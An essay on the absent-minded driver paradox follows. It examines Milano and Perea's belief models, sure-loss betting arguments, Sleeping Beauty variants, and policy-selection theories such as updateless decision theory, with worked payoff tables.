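Milano and Perea offer two models of the driver, and the bets concern the second. The first redefines absent-mindedness to mean that the driver may fail to notice an exit, in which case he drives past it whatever he intended and forgets it. He may miss neither exit, only the first, only the second, or both. If he intends to continue, he always reaches the motel. If he intends to exit, his payoffs in these four cases are 0, 4, 0 and 1, respectively.

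When the driver sees an exit, he learns that he will not miss both. Missing both would take him to the motel whatever he intended, so ruling it out can't change which intention is better. If the probability of missing only the first exit is 0.3 and that of missing both is 0.1, the expected payoff of exiting is 4 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.3 in the bar and 1.2/0.9, or about 1.33, on the road. The payoff of continuing is 1 in both places. The model satisfies Savage's requirement that states not depend on acts, and it avoids the paradox. But Milano and Perea acknowledge that it reformulates the problem. The original driver sees every exit he reaches and forgets it only afterwards.

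The second model keeps the original story. Its six states pair each of the three ways the trip can end with one of two times. At the earlier time, the driver is at the first exit. At the later time, he is either at the second exit or already on the bad road beyond the first. The model splits the probability of each ending equally between the two times. When the driver sees an exit, he rules out the state in which he is already on the bad road and scales up the probabilities of the other five. With p = 2/3, the numbers are as follows.

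| How the trip ends | Time | Before he sees an exit | After he sees one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motel | Earlier | 4/18 | 4/15 |
| Motel | Later | 4/18 | 4/15 |
| Home | Earlier | 2/18 | 2/15 |
| Home | Later | 2/18 | 2/15 |
| First exit | Earlier | 3/18 | 3/15 |
| First exit | Later | 3/18 | 0 |

The three "earlier" rows now add up to 9/15, which equals the thirder's value of 3/5. Milano and Perea then let p vary, recalculate the table for each value, and choose the p with the highest expected payoff, which is about 0.53.

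They say that the driver learns something at an intersection, namely that he isn't on the bad road, although most of the literature assumes he learns nothing. But the middle column doesn't describe his beliefs in the bar, where he knows that neither time has come. It would fit a driver who had dozed off and woke with no idea whether he was still on the motorway. If the bad road looked just like an intersection, the driver could not rule out any of the six states, and he would choose 2/3.

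Milano and Perea also mention revising the table by imaging, which moves the probability of the excluded state to the most similar remaining one. In that state the trip also ends at the first exit, but the driver hasn't taken it yet. Imaging produces the halfer's beliefs and the answer 2/3 here. Milano and Perea reject it because it exposes the driver to a sure loss.

### A bet in the bar and a bet on the road

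A bookmaker offers the driver one bet in the bar and another at every intersection, all on whether he gets past the first exit. Here is an example for a driver who tosses a coin to decide and continues with probability 2/3.

| | Gets past the first exit | Leaves at the first exit |
|---|---|---|
| Bet in the bar | +8 | −14 |
| Bet at each intersection | −5, twice | +12, once |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

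In the bar, the first bet is worth (2/3)(8) − (1/3)(14) = 2/3, so the driver accepts. A halfer on the road still gives probability 2/3 to getting past the first exit, so the second bet seems to be worth (2/3)(−5) + (1/3)(12) = 2/3, and he accepts that too. He then loses 2 wherever he ends up. A thirder gives probability 4/5 to getting past the first exit, so he values the second bet at −1.6 and refuses it.

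To prove the general result, let h be the driver's probability, on the road, of getting past the first exit. The bar bet pays a if he gets past and b if he doesn't, and each road bet pays c or d. If he accepts both, then

pa + (1 − p)b > 0 and hc + (1 − h)d > 0.

A thirder's odds on getting past are h/(1 − h) = 2p/(1 − p), twice what they were in the bar. Dividing the second inequality by 1 − h and putting in these odds turns it into 2pc + (1 − p)d > 0. Adding the first inequality gives

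p(a + 2c) + (1 − p)(b + d) > 0.

The two brackets are his total winnings in the two cases, so they can't both be negative. Milano and Perea also show how to build a losing set of bets for any other value of h, and the numbers in the table are four times those their method gives for the halfer.

### Does the argument favour 0.53?

The condition on h holds for any p. A thirder satisfies it with h = 4/5 if he continues with probability 2/3, h ≈ 0.69 if he continues with probability 0.53, and h = 8/13 if he continues with probability 4/9. The proof therefore supports a way of forming beliefs but does not settle which coin the driver should use. The driver in Aumann and colleagues' analysis has these beliefs, continues with probability 2/3 as planned, and is safe from a sure loss. Milano and Perea write that committing to the plan made in the bar would expose the driver to a sure loss, but their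 theorem does not show this.

The figure of 0.53 comes from a separate step, which maximises the expected payoff while p varies at both intersections together. Milano and Perea say that their solution doesn't depend on evidential decision theory, but this step supposes, as an evidential thirder would, that the driver uses the same coin every time. For the road bets, by contrast, they have the driver value only the bet in front of him, because they hold that he has no immediate control over his betting at the other time.

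If he valued bets as he values coins, he would suppose that accepting a bet now means also accepting one at the other intersection, and the bookmaker could use different bets to make him lose for certain. Suppose the bar bet pays −12 if he gets past the first exit and +26 if he doesn't, while each road bet pays +5 if he gets past it and −28 if he doesn't. If he accepts every bet, his total is again −2 either way. The next table shows what each road bet is worth to four kinds of driver, with the coin fixed at 2/3 so that they decide only whether to bet.

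| | Road bet of −5 or +12 | Road bet of +5 or −28 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal halfer | +0.67, accepts | −6.00 |
| Evidential halfer | −2.67 | −2.67 |
| Causal thirder | −1.60 | −1.60 |
| Evidential thirder | −5.60 | +2.40, accepts |

All four kinds of driver value the bar bets at 2/3, so the causal halfer is certain to lose 2 in the first case and the evidential thirder is certain to lose 2 in the second. Rachael Briggs had already constructed a sure loss against evidential thirders in Sleeping Beauty's case and proved that the other two pairings, causal thirder and evidential halfer, are safe. Milano and Perea's driver avoids a sure loss on the second set of bets only if he reasons causally about bets and evidentially about coins, and they don't sufficiently justify treating the two differently.

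A driver who treats his betting rule as a policy doesn't need h. He calculates that accepting every road bet would earn an average of 2pc + (1 − p)d per trip. Both road bets average −8/3, so he refuses them. If he accepts only bets with a positive average per trip, their combined average is also positive, so he can't lose on every possible trip. Unlike a causal thirder, he needs to know how many bets he will be offered on each trip. They accept the same bets, though, because his average per trip is her expected value per bet multiplied by the average number of intersections visited.

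The same escape explains why betting hasn't ended the dispute over Sleeping Beauty. Hitchcock sells Beauty a bet on Sunday that costs 15 and pays 30 on tails, and at each waking a bet that costs 10 and pays 20 on heads. A causal halfer takes every bet and loses 5 however the coin lands. Kai Draper and Joel Pust, following Frank Arntzenius, pointed out that an evidential halfer refuses the waking bets, since she expects to lose 20 on tails and gain only 10 on heads. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer position on this basis, arguing that causal decision theory doesn't suit the problem.

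### Rooms of different colours

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty always has the same information when she wakes. Conitzer dropped this assumption and found a set of bets that guarantees a loss for evidential decision theorists, whether they are halfers or thirders. In his example, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday. One coin makes Monday's room white or black, and a second makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Before the experiment, she can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if Tuesday's room is not grey.

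If she takes every bet, she loses 2 whether or not Tuesday's room is grey. She pays 44 and gets back 42 if it is grey, and pays 68 and gets back 66 if it isn't. In a white room, halfers and thirders both give probability 2/3 to Tuesday's room not being grey. The causal decision theorist values the second bet at 22, so she refuses to pay 24 for it. The evidential decision theorist takes her choice as evidence that she would choose the same in a black room, which differs only in colour. She expects a net gain of (2/3)(18) − (1/3)(24) = 4, so she accepts.

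Evaluated from the start, the policy of accepting the second bet loses 3 on average. It looks better in the white room because she has ruled out the case of a black room followed by a grey one, in which accepting in the black room would cost her 24. An evidential decision theorist could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in one room is evidence about her choice in the other. Conitzer finds this unreasonable, since we expect someone who is kind to a person on her left to be kind to people on her right too.

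The original driver has only one observation, so this can't happen to him, but it could on a road with a red sign and a blue sign.

### Bets that pay by the visit, trips that pay once

In his work on additive games, Conitzer warns against judging beliefs by how much they earn when one choice affects the value of another. In his example, Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. A causal Beauty who assumes that her other two choices match each other believes she will gain $100 by pressing Right now. She therefore presses Right every time and gets $100, when always pressing Left would have earned her $200.

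Suppose a biased coin decides the rules, with a 99% chance of this game and a 1% chance of one that pays $100 for every press of Left. She wakes three times in either case, so she should still believe there is a 99% chance that she is playing this game, and she still presses Right. If she mistakenly swapped the two probabilities, she would press Left and earn about twice as much on average, but her belief would still be wrong.

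If the driver's coin is fixed, the bets on his trip are additive, since each has its own payment and none affects the route. His choice of coin is not additive, so a driver who uses p = 0.53 can bet soundly and still earn less per trip than he would with p = 2/3. The driver in the story has one trip, but p = 0.53 would be the right choice if the number of intersections he could visit were limited instead of the number of trips. Suppose the payoffs are in dollars and he can start a new trip whenever one ends, until he has passed through 1,500 intersections. With p = 2/3 he makes about 900 trips and earns $1,200. With p = 0.53 he makes about 982 shorter trips and earns about $1,252.

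### Is 0.53 time-consistent?

Milano and Perea say that the driver isn't inconsistent in changing from 2/3 in the bar to 0.53 on the road, since he has updated correctly on evidence. They consider an objection from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle of reflection, which holds that someone who knows what probability she will give to an event later should give it the same probability now. They reply, drawing on work by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, that the principle can fail if she won't recognise the later moment when it comes. The driver doesn't recognise the first intersection, so his beliefs in the bar needn't match those he will have there.

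This defends the change in his beliefs, but that change doesn't require a new plan. The passenger's probability rises from 1/4 to 1/3, and he still does what he would have planned.

Milano and Perea accept that the two answers conflict if the driver can commit himself in advance. A driver who commits to 2/3 will regret it at the intersection, and committing to 0.53 makes no sense in the bar, so they conclude that neither commitment is rational. He should choose 2/3 if someone makes him fix his coin before he leaves, and 0.53 if he is free to choose on the road. So in the bar he would pay for a lock that kept the coin at 2/3 all night. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected the Sirens to make him irrational, but Milano and Perea can't explain the driver's wish for a lock in the same way, because they insist that he stays rational.

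## Does policy selection remove the paradox?

Milano and Perea's driver would pay in the bar to commit himself to his planned probability p of continuing. A driver who chooses policies doesn't need to, because on the road he compares the same policies by the same formula, 4p − 3p², and gets p = 2/3 again.

Piccione and Rubinstein found a conflict between the principle of sticking to an optimal plan and the principle of acting on present beliefs. A policy-based theory keeps the first and gives up the second. On the road, the driver still maximises an expected payoff, but he doesn't use his belief about where he is to calculate it.

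### One calculation and one answer

One can apply a decision theory to a series of choices either at each choice, taking later choices into account, or once, by comparing complete plans and following the best one. In a LessWrong discussion, one reader argued that the two methods must give the same results, so writing out the plan is wasted effort. Another offered the absent-minded driver as a counterexample. The two methods do agree on ordinary problems with perfect recall, so those problems give no reason to prefer either. Supporters of policy selection conclude that the driver should choose among plans, because doing so earns more in his case and loses nothing in the ordinary ones.

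The driver can always follow Wei Dai's advice to remember the plan or work it out again. He has forgotten how many exits he has passed, but he still knows the payoffs, the layout of the road and the state of his own memory, and he needs nothing else for the calculation.

Wei Dai offered some guesses about why Aumann and colleagues hadn't given this advice. One was that action-optimality may have seemed more natural to Aumann than it is, because it resembles an equilibrium and he was known for his work in game theory. Another was that he and his co-authors were trying to solve one case of time inconsistency, without having in mind the related puzzles that a single theory might solve together.

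In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann and colleagues describe the issue as a comparison between what the driver plans to do at the intersections and what he does when he gets there. If he recomputes his plan on the road, the two agree by construction. That agreement is no evidence about a driver who asks what to do given where he might be, who is the driver they wanted to reassure.

### What the driver should believe

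Wei Dai himself raised the most familiar objection, that updateless decision theory (UDT) gives the right choice but doesn't satisfactorily explain what the driver should believe.

One reply is that the driver only needs to choose to continue with probability 2/3 first, and then calculate α from that choice. This gives him a belief, but it doesn't settle whether he should be a thirder or a halfer. It also doesn't explain why a belief about whether exiting pays 0 or 4 should have no influence on whether he exits.

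Another reader argued that α introduces error because the driver must hold the same belief at both intersections, so whatever value he uses will be wrong at one of them. By that standard, a forecaster who gives rain a 60% chance every day would also be wrong every day. The forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 60% of those days, and the driver's α of 0.6 is well calibrated if 900 of his 1,500 visits are to the first intersection.

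A more radical reply denies that the driver has anything to be uncertain about. According to *Another attempt to explain UDT*, Sleeping Beauty can act as if there were no fact about whether it is Monday or Tuesday: "You're all your copies at once." On this view, the driver is at both intersections until he gets evidence that distinguishes them. Acting as if he were at both may be a good rule, but a passenger with an ordinary memory would know which exit was coming up, so there is a fact the driver doesn't know.

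The driver can make his decisions without a belief about which intersection he is at. Suppose that someone offers him 1.5 at every intersection to give up the trip. A causal thirder who expects to refuse at the other intersection values the trip at 8/5, so he refuses here too, and averages 4/3. A driver who compares policies accepts, as he would have in the bar, because accepting gives him 1.5 on every trip. Policy selection therefore removes the conflict between his choices, but it doesn't settle how likely he should think it is that he is at the first exit.

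### Whether choosing here settles the act there

Aumann and colleagues hold that the driver can determine his action only at the intersection where he is. A driver who picks a policy on the road also seems to pick his action at the other intersection, which he may already have passed.

One forum contributor changed the story so that the driver never acts twice. With a small probability ε, he decides at the first intersection and a predictor decides at the second by simulating what he would do there. With the same probability, the roles are reversed. The rest of the time, the predictor decides at both. If the simulated driver tosses a separate coin, the average payoff is 4p − 3p² in every case, so 2/3 is still the best rule, even though the driver now claims control of at most one toss. The contributor was writing about infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in environments too complex to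 model fully, and said that an infra-Bayesian agent would learn the best policy, but more slowly for smaller ε. However, the new story is a version of Newcomb's problem, so it will persuade only those who already think that an agent should take the predictor's simulation into account when choosing.

Some philosophers have tried to get the same result from causation alone. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, an Oxford thesis, proposes policy-based causal decision theory. It uses the ordinary causal formula but intervenes on a different variable. The agent's causal diagram contains a node for her policy, with an arrow from that node to her act, and she picks the act a with the highest value of

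the sum over outcomes o of Cr(o | do(POLICY = "I am the kind of agent who does a here")) · U(o),

where Cr is her degree of belief and U the value of the outcome. For the driver, the policy node is a common cause of both tosses. Setting it to "continues with probability p" changes both, and since Barnett's theory does not condition on what the agent observes, the formula gives 4p − 3p².

Barnett answers the objection that nobody can choose a policy by arguing that a policy is only a collection of pairs, each matching a decision problem with an act, so anyone who is free to choose the act is free to choose the policy. Another objection is that policy selection changes the problem, and the reply is that the theory still recommends an act and changes only how the agent evaluates it.

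These answers seem fair, but locating the policy node in time raises a problem. Barnett places it at the earliest physical system that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. The driver's procedure existed before he entered the bar, so at an intersection he has to suppose a change in his own past. Barnett accepts this, and writes of choosing "to have been" a certain kind of agent. Anyone who thought that control over the next exit was magical will probably find this at least as magical.

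The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn reached a similar theory by treating the agent's decision as the common cause of her act and of any prediction of it. His simplified diagram has an arrow from the act to the earlier prediction. Spohn regards this arrow as shorthand for the common cause and denies that it represents backwards causation. In the driver's case, the arrow would run from the current toss to the other one, and the shorthand would be harmless because the same decision procedure produces both tosses.

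### A driver who never planned

A driver who did no thinking in the bar and first considers the matter at an intersection has no plan to keep. In a passage that Wei Dai quoted, Aumann and colleagues remark that a driver who chose nothing beforehand "will have some hard thinking to do". Wei Dai asked why it should be hard, when the driver could just calculate the plan now. It is unclear whether he has reason to follow the plan that would have been best from the bar if he never considered the problem there.

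*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* traces the policy's authority to something like cooperation with one's past self. This would explain why a driver should keep a promise he made in the bar, but it gives a driver who made no promise less reason to follow the policy. In the philosopher Christopher Meacham's version, the agent chooses a single strategy covering every decision problem she might face, and evaluates it by the credences she ought to have had before she had any evidence. Barnett objects that it is hard to say why those credences should guide her now.

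I think the driver doesn't need to give the view from the bar any special authority. He wants the trip to turn out well, and nothing he sees at an intersection rules out any way the trip might go. The view from the bar is a convenient way of averaging over possible trips, and he can do that averaging on the road even if he never did it at the bar.

Barnett gives an example in which an earlier viewpoint should not bind you. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to you. If you preregistered last year, you get a $100 discount, but you can't remember whether you did. The best plan was to preregister and then join, for a gain of $50. If the probability that you preregistered is c, joining now is worth 50c − 50(1 − c), so you should join only if c is at least one half. A theory that told you to carry out the best plan regardless of c would have you join even if you had not preregistered,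 paying $600 for something worth $550. Barnett avoids this by counting two policies as different only if they differ in the present act, and by treating the earlier act as independent of the policy.

The driver is also unsure about an earlier act, but that act came from the rule he is now evaluating. We can give him a past of the other kind. Suppose that a friend who always continues starts the trip, and that a fair coin in the bar decides whether the driver takes the wheel before the first exit or between the two. The driver remembers neither the handover nor any exit. His trip is worth

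½(4p − 3p²) + ½(4 − 3p),

which is highest at p = 1/6. This is Piccione and Rubinstein's formula with α fixed at 1/2. Here it is right to keep α fixed, because the friend's driving produced the chance that the first exit has gone by, and that chance stays the same whatever p is.

### Recomputing the plan when there are several information sets

On the LessWrong post "Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions", a commenter called Perplexed accused Wei Dai of misreading Aumann and his co-authors and then condescending to them. Perplexed said they had never abandoned the plan made in the bar, and had only shown how the driver should reason if he insists on reasoning at an intersection. One reason to insist comes from Reinhard Selten's work in game theory, where a decision that seemed rational in advance must still seem rational when the time comes.

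Wei Dai answered that Aumann and colleagues call the plan correct but don't tell the driver to recalculate it on the road. On his reading, they want the driver to calculate the plan before he starts, remember it, find all the action-optimal values at each intersection, and pick the one that matches the plan. Perplexed accepted this description and withdrew a claim that one of their footnotes endorsed recalculating, but argued that in more complicated problems their procedure might be the only correct one. Wei Dai replied that every planning-optimal choice is also action-optimal, so their procedure leads to the plan, and if the procedure is correct, recalculating the plan must be correct too.

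Perplexed then made a narrower claim, that recalculating is sure to work only if all the decision points lie in one information set. If the driver gains information and acts on it, he might do better to use the plan for his first move and action-optimality from then on. In Perplexed's example, a driver comes to a junction where a billboard shows the menu at his favourite restaurant, Casa de Maria. If it offers chile, he will want to turn south towards the restaurant, and if it offers enchiladas, which he dislikes, he will probably want to turn north and try Marcello's Pizza. Each road has two identical intersections, and under a cloudy sky he can't tell which road he is on. Perplexed offered to work out the example in detail, and Wei Dai said he would wait for it.

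The example had no payoffs, so the ones here are only illustrative. The two menus are equally likely, and by the time the driver reaches an intersection he has forgotten the billboard. On chile days the south road has the usual payoffs of 0, 4 and 1. On enchilada days every outcome on it pays 0. On the north road, the first exit leads to Marcello's and pays 1 on any day, and every other outcome pays 0.

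| Policy | Chile days | Enchilada days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always turn north, then exit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| South for chile, north for enchiladas, then continue with probability 1/2 | 5/4 | 1/2 | 7/8 |
| Always turn south, then continue with probability 2/3 | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The best policy is to ignore the menu, turn north and exit. If the driver recalculates this whole plan at the billboard and again on the road, he follows it at every point and gets a payoff of 1. Perplexed's procedure also gets 1, because exiting is the only action-optimal choice after the planned turn north. No procedure could beat the plan on average, because any procedure that uses only what the driver can observe amounts to one of the policies he has already compared.

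Perplexed's warning does apply to a driver who plans afresh from the billboard. On seeing chile, he calculates that he could turn south and continue with probability 2/3, for an expected payoff of 4/3, and turns south. On seeing enchiladas, he turns north, meaning to exit. But he forgets these intentions on the road, so he has to use the same probability p of continuing on both days. Given those turns, the best p is 1/2, for an average payoff of 7/8. This policy passes Aumann and colleagues' test at the billboard and at the intersections, so the test gives him no reason to change it. The trouble comes from planning at the billboard as if it were a new bar, so "recompute the plan" has to mean recomputing the plan for both menus.

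Wei Dai's answer to Perplexed also relies on the tree's information sets dividing the decision points into separate groups. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* drops this assumption and constructs a case in which the planning-optimal strategy is not action-optimal. In a simple illustration, the payoff of the first exit is raised to 2, and the driver always recognises the second exit when he is there. At the first, he is unsure which exit he is at, and it doesn't occur to him that he would have recognised the second. His best plan is to continue when unsure and exit when sure, which yields 4. At the first exit, however, he thinks both positions equally likely, so exiting seems to be worth 3 and continuing 2.5. He therefore exits and gets 2. A driver who recognises neither exit could average 7/3 by continuing with probability 1/3. Board also finds that an agent with more information may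 do worse than one with less.

A policy chooser who knew of this blind spot would continue when unsure and get a payoff of 4. But he would have to know of it when choosing, and he could use the same knowledge to work out where he was.

### Choosing a policy before one has finished thinking

So far the driver has been able to calculate the value of every policy. On longer roads he may not be able to, since Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) showed that finding the best plan is NP-hard in general. Policy selection still defines the right answer in those cases, but the driver may be unable to work out what it is.

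A related difficulty is deciding when to choose a policy. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) considers an agent that uses a logical inductor, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent runs the inductor for a short time and uses the resulting rough beliefs to choose a policy, which specifies how to use the better beliefs from a longer run.

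The reason for choosing early is clearest in a puzzle about a bet on a mathematical fact, such as whether some distant digit of π is even. A reliable predictor asks the agent for money if the digit is odd and gives her a larger sum if it is even, but only if she is someone who would pay when asked. Paying looks worthwhile only before she has worked out the digit, so she should choose her policy by then. But if she chooses too early, her beliefs are so poor that she may choose a silly policy. abramdemski offers no principle for finding the right moment and calls the method "a dirty trick". In the comments, Martín Soto argues that no general solution exists, because choosing too early or too late just means having learned too little or too much.

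The method may also fail in the Troll Bridge problem. The agent gets 5 for staying put and 10 for crossing a bridge, but if she crosses while trying out a random policy, a troll blows up the bridge and she gets 0. According to a proof sketch that abramdemski had not checked in detail, an agent who thinks for long enough will prove that crossing gets her 0, and will stay put except when she is trying out a random policy. The researcher Paul Christiano doubted the argument.

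Neither problem affects the driver on the original road, who can do the algebra in the bar or at either intersection and get the same result. The timing would matter if he couldn't finish before setting off. If he left with a rough plan and found a better value of p between the exits, he would use different values at the two exits, whereas the formula 4p − 3p² assumes a policy with the same p at both. abramdemski notes a similar limitation, that the agent's policy is "locked-in" and the theory doesn't allow for an agent who keeps thinking about which policy to use.

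Wei Dai has become less confident in UDT. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he wrote that he was "really not sure at this point whether UDT is even on the right track", and that its supporters might have interested more philosophers by presenting it as a source of new problems. One of these problems is that values which refer to oneself or to the present moment are not stable under reflection. An agent who wants money for "me, now" will disagree with an exact copy of herself about who should have it, and UDT evaluates policies as if there were no such disagreement. The driver avoids this conflict because he is paid once for the trip, whichever intersection he is at. If each visit to an intersection had its own payoff and he cared only about the present one, he could no longer assume that the policy he chose at the bar would get him what he wants on the road.
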